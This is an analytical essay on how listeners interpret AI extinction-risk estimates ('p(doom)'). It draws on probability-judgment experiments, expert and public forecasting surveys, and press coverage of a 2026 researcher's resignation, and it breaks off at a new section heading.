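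Someone who hears another person's estimate doesn't have to judge the probabilities, because the forecaster has already supplied both. The listener can accept the 10% and the 90% and still picture only one of the futures inside the 90%, without breaking any rule of probability. Support theory is about how much probability people assign to a description. It doesn't predict which future they picture when they hear "not doom", so it can't show by itself that they picture the status quo.

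Experiments on support theory show how little people unpack an "everything else" category without help. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford about university students, each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, participants learned one course the student had taken, such as statistics or French literature, and judged the probability of one particular major. The instructions even pointed out that giving a major 35% meant giving the other majors 65%. Each participant eventually judged all four majors for each course, with a different student each time.

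The four probabilities for a course should have added up to 100%, but only seven of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. When the alternative to a major was described only as "some other major", participants gave too little weight to the other three majors and rated the named one too likely. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found that physicians also discounted possibilities that a description left unspecified.

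The totals at Stanford were higher for courses that seemed related to all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that seemed related to none. Koehler and colleagues explain this by supposing that the stronger the case for the outcome in question, the less thoroughly people go through the alternatives. If w is the share of their separate support that the alternatives keep when lumped together, then:

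w = 1 − b × s(A)

where b is a positive number estimated from the data. Applied to AI, the formula suggests that a listener who finds the case for extinction compelling will give less thought to the various ways it might not happen. Nobody appears to have checked whether that is so.

A side result from the same paper comes closer to the status-quo reading. A separate group of 46 students rated, from 0 to 10, how related each course was to each of the four majors and to "the social sciences as a whole". French literature scored 3.36 for the social sciences as a whole, which was closer to its highest score for a single major (3.5, for sociology) than to its average across the four (2.8). Koehler and colleagues suggest that people judging the whole category thought of the one member that fitted best. Someone who pictures ordinary life when thinking of "not doom" would be doing something similar.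 But the paper mentions this only in passing, and the pattern doesn't hold for every course. The overall rating for statistics was close to the average of its four scores and well below the highest.

### Saying 90% without feeling it

People who say "10% and 90%" may not feel as certain as those numbers imply. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argued that asking for a percentage prompts people to divide 100 points between the possibilities, which they wouldn't otherwise do. He gave 440 students at Iowa State University short scenarios. In one, two politicians competed for an award, and either both were strong candidates or both were weak. Some students rated each candidate's chances as a percentage, and others chose from 11 phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain".

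Windschitl scored each answer from 0 to 10 and added up the scores for the two candidates. With percentages, the total was 9.9 for the weak pair and 10.5 for the strong pair, both close to the correct 10. With phrases, it rose from 10.3 to 12.4. The students who used phrases could think that both candidates were likely to win, although only one could win. A phrase has no exact percentage value, so the important result is the rise, not the totals. In the other scenario with two outcomes, the totals with phrases rose only from 11.3 to 12.0.

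In an earlier study that Windschitl describes, people imagined holding 22 raffle tickets while others held 56. How certain they felt of winning depended on whether one rival held many of the 56 or several rivals held equal shares, but the probability they stated did not. If people respond to AI forecasts the same way, a 10% chance of doom might feel different to someone who sees a single alternative than to someone who sees a dozen.

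People can also think differently about an event than about its absence. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and Don MacGregor in which one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it. The typical answer was about 13,000, fairly close to the true figure of 16,250. Another group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies, and their typical answer was equivalent to only 131 deaths per 100,000. Both questions were about the same death rate, but the answers differed by a factor of about 100. Some of the gap may reflect which numbers sound natural on each scale. Even so, the second group clearly didn't start from a good estimate of the deaths and work backwards.

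### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

People can also misunderstand a percentage because they don't know what it is a percentage of. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on about three in ten of the days that follow weather like today's. The researchers offered this meaning as one option, alongside rain for 30% of the time tomorrow and rain in 30% of the region.

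About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. Between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did, and the most common choice in each of those four cities was "30% of the time". People in each of the four also picked the meteorologists' meaning as the least appropriate more often than any other. Several people in New York and Berlin, explaining the forecast in their own words, said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A young woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

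Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that when people hear a percentage without being told what class of events it refers to, they fill one in, and neither side is likely to notice a misunderstanding. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have them, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

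These mistakes also change what people take the remaining probability to mean. When a meteorologist forecasts a 30% chance of rain, the other 70% refers to days that stay dry, but someone who thinks it will rain 30% of the time takes it to mean the dry hours of a day on which rain is certain. A listener who misunderstands what "10% doom" refers to could likewise take the other 90% to mean, for instance, that nine out of ten experts expect no serious trouble.

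How many people misread a rain forecast depends on how the question is worded. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, only 3% thought the percentage referred to time and 3% thought it referred to the region. That study worded its options more fully, and the main confusion was over whether the rain had to fall at one particular spot or anywhere in the region. In the 2002 survey, misreading the forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. Those who understood it said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was about 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region.

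The rain study is good evidence that people fill gaps in a probability statement without realising it. But the gap in a rain forecast is what the 30% refers to, and everyone already knows what a dry day is like. With AI, a listener might understand the 10% perfectly and have no idea what the other 90% would be like.

### Sorting outcomes into good and bad

Even people who know about the range of possible outcomes may not keep it in mind. In studies with 1,851 participants in total, Fisher and Keil (2018, *The Binary Bias*) found that people summarising evidence tend to sort it into two groups and compare them. When scientific reports conflicted, participants paid attention to which side each report supported but gave too little weight to how strongly it did so. People did the same when judging menu prices and factories' carbon emissions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's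 *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*.

Suppose, for example, that one restaurant has customer ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, and another has 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The averages are 3.8 and 2.8, but someone who counts only good and bad ratings will see three good and two bad for each. *Seeing Stars* (Fisher et al., 2018) found that people separate fours and fives from ones and twos but distinguish too little within each group.

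A listener with the same habit could sort futures into "AI kills us" and "AI doesn't kill us", and pay little attention to the differences within the second group. However, p(doom) already divides the future in two, so the forecaster has done the sorting before the listener hears the number. The participants in these studies also saw all the ratings or reports, while someone who hears only p(doom) gets no description of the futures in the second group. Nor does the bias explain why a listener would assume that the present continues, since someone who reduces everything to "bad" and "good" could as easily hear "90% paradise" as "90% normal".

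### Why people might picture the present

The experiments so far suggest why a listener might overlook the variety of futures without a catastrophe. To read a risk estimate as the odds of business as usual, the listener must also assume that those futures would look like the present.

Everyday gambles may encourage this, because many of them work like the asteroid. Someone who loses a raffle is where they were before, minus the price of the ticket. People who have learned about risk from such cases could reasonably expect things to stay as they were if the event doesn't happen.

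People also tend to base their expectations on what they have lived through. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s. He found that they had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred, and the worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. They saw the future, in his words, "as a mirror of that past". Similarly, sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and fall as memories fade.

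On this account, people should find both transformative AI and extinction hard to imagine, because nobody has lived through either. The flood-plain residents underestimated disasters, and people who think as they did might dismiss the 10% as well as misjudge the 90%. People can also imagine things they haven't experienced. Slovic and colleagues point out that a vivid film such as *Jaws* can distort people's sense of a risk, and many films depict worlds full of intelligent machines. Someone who has watched a lot of them may find a future transformed by AI easier to picture than another few decades of the present.

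### A direct test

A simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly split people into two groups. One group would read that an AI researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2060 at 10%, and that she gave no other forecast. The other would read only that she studies the long-term effects of AI. Both groups would describe, in their own words, what she probably expects life to be like in 2060 if AI hasn't killed everyone. People who didn't know which group an answer came from would sort the answers into "much like today", "greatly changed" and "can't tell".

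"Can't tell" is the right answer, since 10% is compatible with both Carol's beliefs and Dan's. If the people who saw the estimate answered "much like today" more often than those who didn't, seeing the estimate would be making the status-quo reading more likely. If both groups gave that answer equally often, people would be making the assumption whether or not they saw an estimate. If most people answered "greatly changed" or "can't tell", the results would count against the hypothesis.

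The researchers should first ask people to answer in their own words, because a list of possible outcomes could remind them of futures they hadn't considered. Asking for numbers can also affect later answers. In a second experiment, Windschitl found that students who had first given percentages then made different choices, more in line with the rule that as one outcome becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely. After the written answers, the researchers could ask everyone to divide 100 points among the outcomes, once for what they think the forecaster believes and once for what they believe themselves.

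It is important to ask people both what they expect and what they think the forecaster expects, because many people may think that transformative AI is unlikely. If they expect life in 2060 to be much like today, that is their own forecast, and it may turn out to be right. They misread the estimate only if they assume that the forecaster agrees with them. The points they assign to each outcome could help separate the forecast from the misreading. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and a reader thinks there is a 60% chance of ordinary life if it doesn't. If the reader projects that view onto the forecaster, they will give ordinary life 54 of the remaining 90 points on her behalf. Someone who assumes she expects ordinary life whenever AI doesn't kill everyone will give it all 90.

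Testing other explanations would require more questions. Some people may count mass unemployment or dictatorship as an "AI catastrophe" even when the text says "kill everyone", so the outcomes left over for them really are closer to ordinary life. The researchers could ask them which of these outcomes the 10% includes. Others may expect AI to transform the world but not their own lives. Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which most people thought they were better drivers than average and more likely than average to live past 80, so the experiment should ask separately about the world and about the respondent.

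It's also possible that people who hear "10%" never think about the other 90% until a researcher asks. Windschitl suggests that people often underweight or ignore the evidence for the alternative in everyday judgements. To check for this, a third group could read the estimate and explain in their own words what it means, without being asked what happens otherwise. If hardly any of them mentioned the remaining probability, people in the other groups might have made up the answer "much like today" when asked.

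## What surveys ask about the outcomes other than catastrophe

Nobody seems to have run a test like that on listeners, but researchers have surveyed forecasters for years. Their answers can show whether people who think a catastrophe is unlikely also expect life to stay ordinary, but only if the questions cover more than extinction.

### Five possible outcomes

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those it reached answered, 2,778 in all. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The respondents' guesses about timing have held up poorly. The paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that respondents expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a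 long-standing open problem in mathematics. Their views on how very capable AI would affect the world depend less on the date.

One question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these results:

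| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

The medians for the other four outcomes add up to only 70%, not the 95% left after subtracting the 5% median for "extremely bad" from 100%. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, because the median respondent usually differs from one outcome to another. The means do add up to 100%, so they are the better guide to what respondents expected instead of extinction.

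The researchers' mean estimates were 52% for good outcomes, 21% for neutral ones, 18% for ones that were bad on balance and 9% for extremely bad ones. About a fifth of the 91% that a listener might take to be the safe part of the forecast therefore went to bad outcomes.

Grace and colleagues also found that most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

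### What "more or less neutral" measures

Someone looking for business as usual in that table would probably pick "more or less neutral", although that category doesn't measure how ordinary life would be. If all the neutral outcomes were ordinary life, business as usual would have a 21% chance, far below the 91% that the status-quo reading gives it.

The five options form a scale from good to bad. Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the same question to machine-learning researchers in 2019. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), numbers the options from 2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, with neutral as 0. An outcome can score 0 because little happens or because enormous benefits and harms cancel out. If AI cured most diseases and also ended democracy, some people would call the result neutral, even though it would not be business as usual.

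Respondents could also place business as usual elsewhere on the scale. Most people would probably say that the mobile phone has done more good than harm, so a researcher who expected AI to matter about as much could reasonably put that future under "on balance good", though that would be an oddly small effect for machines that can do every job.

Another survey question comes closer to measuring how much would change. AI Impacts asked 298 of the respondents how likely it was that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. At ten times the present rate, a decade would bring as much new technology as a century does now. A similar group gave a median probability of 60% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI.

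Many of these researchers doubted that AI progress would suddenly explode. AI Impacts described an argument that AI doing its own research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked 299 respondents whether it was broadly correct. Only 29% called it likely or quite likely, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The typical respondent seems to have expected very large changes over decades, but was quite unsure whether they would come quickly.

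The median respondent left a 20% chance of no such speed-up within thirty years, almost the same as the average probability for "neutral". That could be a coincidence, or some people may have used "neutral" to mean that not much happens. AI Impacts asked all participants the five-outcome question and has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether those who doubted the speed-up gave "neutral" a higher probability.

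The median for "neutral" may also have been 20% because people divided 100 points equally among the five options. It was the same whether they worked in industry or academia, whether they had studied in Asia or North America, and whether or not they had thought a lot about the subject. The students who judged why a car wouldn't start gave most of their probability to whichever causes they saw in the diagram, and AI researchers may do something similar with outcomes. If so, splitting "neutral" into "little changes" and "great changes that balance out" might give the two a higher total than "neutral" got alone.

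### Earlier answers to the same question

AI Impacts reused a question from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than AI Impacts' definition, requiring only that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the mean probability for each outcome. The last column gives the median probability that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI.

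| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI theory conference | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 50% |
| Everyone | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 75% |

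The groups' answers don't consistently support the idea that some people use "neutral" for a future with less change. People at the AGI conferences were the most confident that superintelligence would follow, and they gave the least probability to "neutral" and the most to the two extremes combined, which fits the idea. But people at the theory conference were the next most confident about superintelligence, and they gave "neutral" the most probability of any group. The groups were also small, with only 26 people from the Greek association and 29 of the most-cited authors.

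Müller and Bostrom summarised the answers as a one-in-three chance that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. Respondents put about three-quarters of the remaining two-thirds on good or extremely good outcomes, all in a world where machines can do most people's jobs. A reader could easily mistake that two-thirds for the chance that the world carries on as it is.

The 524 researchers in Zhang's 2019 survey gave a median probability of 16% to a "neutral" outcome and 2% to an "extremely bad" one. Across these surveys, the typical probability for a neutral outcome stayed between 16% and 21% for a decade, while AI changed enormously. This could be because the question's format strongly influenced the answers, but it could equally be because researchers' views of the long run didn't change much.

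An even older poll covered the risk and AI's other effects in separate questions. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie also asked about industrial spin-offs and contributions to the study of the brain, so a respondent who dismissed the risk could still say that AI would matter.

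### Asking about extinction by itself

AI Impacts also asked each participant one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no list of other outcomes. The average answer was 16.2% when the question was about "future AI advances" in general, 14.4% when it added a limit of 100 years, and 19.4% when it was about people's inability to control AI. All three are well above the 9% that "extremely bad" received when it was one of five options.

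Support theory predicts a gap in this direction, because the extinction questions lump all the alternatives together. The gap is more striking because only the five-outcome question assumed that HLMI would arrive. Without that assumption, extinction should be less likely, since HLMI might never arrive.

These results fit support theory, but they aren't a clean test of it because the wording of the questions also differed in other ways. Some respondents may not have thought of disempowerment when they saw "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5% for "extremely bad" and for two of the extinction questions, and 10% for the third, so most of the gap between the means comes from people who gave high numbers. The gap was smaller in 2022, when the mean was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general extinction question, though only 149 people answered the extinction question.

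Wording had a much larger effect among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or one in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was about one in 15 million, lower by a factor of about 750,000.

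People may write 5% when they mean only "unlikely", because numbers far below 1% feel unnatural on a percentage scale. The two heart-attack questions produced a similar gap. The lightning example could also have pulled answers too far down, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' expertise may have made them less susceptible, and note that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers.

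The change of wording raised the remaining probability only from 95% to about 99.99999%. Nobody had asked the graduates about ordinary life, and they could have given either answer while expecting AI to transform the world. Someone who misread either figure as the odds of ordinary life would be very confident that it would continue.

Wording also affects how likely a future without transformative AI appears. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who considered when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those who considered every *occupation* gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Taken at face value, the first answer implies at most a 50% chance that such machines won't exist by mid-century, while the second implies a chance well above 50%.

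### How large an impact by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a three-year survey that asks directly how much AI will change society. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP, says the panel collects monthly forecasts from experts such as computer scientists and economists, from members of the public, and from "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

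One LEAP question uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by the breadth of their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (of the epoch). Panelists divide their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040.

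The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave similar answers of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The experts' figures add up to 70%, which leaves 30% for level 7, the level of credit cards, and everything below it.

If a change the size of electricity is too big to count as business as usual, the average expert gave business as usual at most a 30% chance. A stricter reader might count only levels 9 and 10 as transformative, because only those are clearly as large as the agricultural revolution. Together they have a probability of 35%. The other 65% would then include futures in which AI matters as much as electricity did, and daily life would change noticeably in those futures. These estimates are for 2040, only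 fourteen years after the survey. A forecast for 2100 would presumably give a small impact a lower probability, because AI would have had sixty more years to reach the higher levels.

The forecasts had also risen since the panel first answered this question in the summer of 2025. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

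The scale measures the size of the impact but not whether it is good. AI that ended disease and AI that ended humanity could both reach level 10, so the 11% may include a good deal of catastrophe. The AI Impacts options rank futures from good to bad but don't measure how different they are from the present. To learn what the experts expect if there is no catastrophe, a reader needs to know both how good and how different they think the same future would be.

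LEAP asked whether AI's impact would be good or bad separately from how large it would be. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters. These are shares of people, so multiplying them by the probability of each level doesn't give the chance of, say, a level 9 impact that is also good. An expert who expects a positive impact overall may still think the largest impacts would be the worst.

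### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first survey also described three possible scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, settle most customer complaints, and write a song as good as a record label's. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

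A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had announced the panel, objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. The critic put the chance of AI gaining such abilities by 2030 at well under 0.1%, and complained that someone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had no option to choose.

One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that the Richter question covered a wider range of outcomes.

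On software at least, the critic's estimate now looks far too low. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate. But the complaint about the missing option still matters. Because the question had no separate option for a world where AI barely improves, readers can't tell how much of the "slow" result refers to that world and how much to one where AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

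The scenarios also describe what AI can do, and the instructions warned that regulation or slow adoption could keep people from using it. Even the rapid scenario doesn't specify how much daily life will have changed by 2030, and economists who considered a similar scenario expected growth of only about 4% a year.

Another criticism was that the institute misinterpreted the numbers. It originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched events. An expert who expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario isn't giving it a 23% chance of happening, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

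Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, of the panel to choose "rapid", although her probability of rapid progress is 20%. Another panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives rapid progress no chance, would also answer 26% if he expected that share of the panel to call it rapid.

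The Forecasting Research Institute defended asking experts to forecast how panelists would vote because it can check those forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also trusts the panel's judgement more than any one member's. But it accepted that it had described the result wrongly, and by December 2025 it had corrected the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

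The correction fixed the description but couldn't recover the probabilities. At least one superforecaster admitted answering with a personal probability of each scenario, and others probably did the same, so the published averages mix two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. The institute fairly pointed out that this was one question among many and that the report's main findings had other support. The Richter results don't depend on this question.

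### The risk in a slow world and in a rapid one

In May and June 2026 LEAP used slow and rapid progress in a more helpful way, by asking how likely a catastrophe would be in each case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these chances of AI causing one:

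| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 90% left over in the bottom right-hand corner covers worlds in which, by 2030, AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, so it can't be the chance of business as usual. Life would stay ordinary in such a world only if people chose not to use AI much or were slow to adopt it.

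The slow scenario specifies only what happens up to 2030, so the 98% in its row isn't the probability of ordinary life, though it's easier to misread that way than the figures in the other rows. AI could progress slowly until 2030 and transform the world in 2045. That future would count towards the 98% as long as no more than a tenth of humanity died.

The remaining probability also covers many disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and nearly all such events would fall far short of that threshold. A permanent dictatorship that killed hardly anyone would also fall short of it, although many people would count that as an existential catastrophe.

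The panel's other forecasts describe part of what could happen without a catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040. The median expert also expects the cybercrime losses Americans report to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid, or to $46 billion if it is slow. These questions were about harms, and the institute planned to ask about benefits in its next survey.

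### Short timelines, and "business as usual" as a policy

People who expect powerful AI very soon give the lowest odds to life continuing as usual. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a 2025 survey by the AI Digest. Its 421 forecasters came mostly from the AI Digest's monthly newsletter and posts on X, so they were not typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

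If "expected" means "thought more likely than not", nine out of ten of these forecasters gave less than a 50% chance of reaching 2040 without HLMI. Someone who heard that one of them had a 15% p(doom) and inferred an 85% chance of normal life would badly misunderstand what that forecaster believed. The forecasters might be wrong about HLMI, and their one-year predictions are only weak evidence of how accurate they will be about 2040. They did fairly well over that year, predicting a score of 40% on a very hard mathematics test that AI went on to pass at 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

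Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts and used "business as usual" in its policy sense. If an expert gave a 10% risk "under business as usual", the other 90% might well include outcomes in which companies automate most jobs. But a reader who saw the phrase next to the number could easily think it described daily life.

### What the public expects

Pollsters often ask the public about individual changes well short of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues compare several 2023 polls with their own survey of AI researchers. Gallup found that 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment, and in a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs. Of the researchers, 47% thought a scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless deserved substantial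 or extreme concern.

The last of these describes an enormous change that almost everyone could survive. Gallup's question is much less specific, since AI could reduce the number of jobs by 1% or by 90%. Questions about concern are also hard to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about their own, a person may be concerned about an outcome either because it is likely or because it would be terrible. In their survey, 73% of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% about worsening inequality. Most of them therefore took such futures seriously, but we can't convert their answers into shares of the probability left over from p(doom).

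More recently, in spring 2026, 42.0% of LEAP's public panel expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, a smaller share than among experts or superforecasters. About two-thirds of both the public and the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 48.6% of the public and 72.7% of experts thought it would make people better at solving problems. Someone could give either of these last two answers whether they expected life to change a little or a lot.

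The Technological Richter Scale comes closest, among the questions LEAP's public panel answered, to offering great change without catastrophe as an answer. Respondents can choose level 8 or 9 to say that AI will matter as much as electricity or agriculture without predicting a disaster. The public chose lower levels than the experts. Among panel members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level for 2040 rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, still much closer to credit cards than to electricity.

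The public also expected less harm. It put the chance of the AI accident or attack at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%. It expected slower progress too, with a median date of 2037 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks, compared with the experts' 2030. On these questions, at least, the public seems less afraid of AI than doubtful that it will do very much.

This makes the status-quo reading harder to detect, because people who expect AI to have a modest impact will describe an ordinary future whether or not they have heard a p(doom). LEAP's results suggest that they would often be wrong to assume an expert agrees, though an average can hide a wide spread of opinion in both groups.

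### Which questions leave room for the mistake

None of these surveys offered ordinary life as the only alternative to catastrophe, so none of them directly implies that avoiding catastrophe means the status quo continues. The labels "neutral" and "business as usual" come closest, because both sound like a world without much change.

When a survey asks only about extinction, readers can assume that the remaining probability is business as usual. In a 2022 forecasting exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. A superforecaster who answered 0.38% could have expected AI to amount to little or people to handle it well. Questions about optimism have the same problem. When the Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors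 in 2023, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". An optimist might expect a world without disease, or might only expect concern about AI to fade.

The Richter question does the most to prevent the mistake, because the experts who answered it put most of their probability on large changes. Giving the risk separately for slow and rapid progress also helps, since anyone who sees the 10% for rapid progress knows roughly what AI can do in the other 90%. The five-outcome question helps only partly. It assumes that machines can do every job, and its remaining outcomes range from very good to bad, but a person who hears only "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" learns neither.

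## How experts and the press present the remaining probability

Most people learn about AI risk from the news, where one estimate was prominent in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on training large models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and a colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

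Axios counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post. Hubinger named an outcome and a period, which is more than King finds in most uses of p(doom), but his post didn't indicate what he expects if AI doesn't kill everyone. Coxon came closer to describing that future when he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". People who survived the arrival of such systems would live differently than they do now. But Coxon meant the passage as a warning, so a reader could easily think it described only the 10%.

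### How the estimate changed in the retelling

Some writers changed the deadline in Hubinger's estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his words correctly but a few lines later described them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The headline of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), gives the same date. Both writers may have confused Coxon's "end of the decade", which is around 2030, with Hubinger's "next decade", which runs to 2036. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, wrote "within the decade", which could mean either.

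An earlier deadline lowers the risk and raises the remaining probability. If the risk were the same every year, only about four of Hubinger's ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, leaving a 96% chance of getting that far.

Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, got the year right but confused two men. Coxon, whose job was training models, quit, while Hubinger, who gave the ten-year estimate, stayed. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and added that the figure applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not included. The added condition could lead a reader to suppose that the risk is smaller once companies take precautions, and so that the remaining probability is larger than 90%.

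The outcome attached to an estimate can change too. The day before Coxon resigned, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence. UnHerd (2026) reported his claim that the heads of AI companies put the chance of it ending all human life at 10–25%. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) attributes the same range to Dario Amodei, but for a "catastrophic outcome", which people might survive. Sobel's version may therefore overstate the risk of extinction. It also distorts the remaining 75–90%, which would now include any catastrophe Amodei had counted that left people alive.

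### What ten pieces gave their readers

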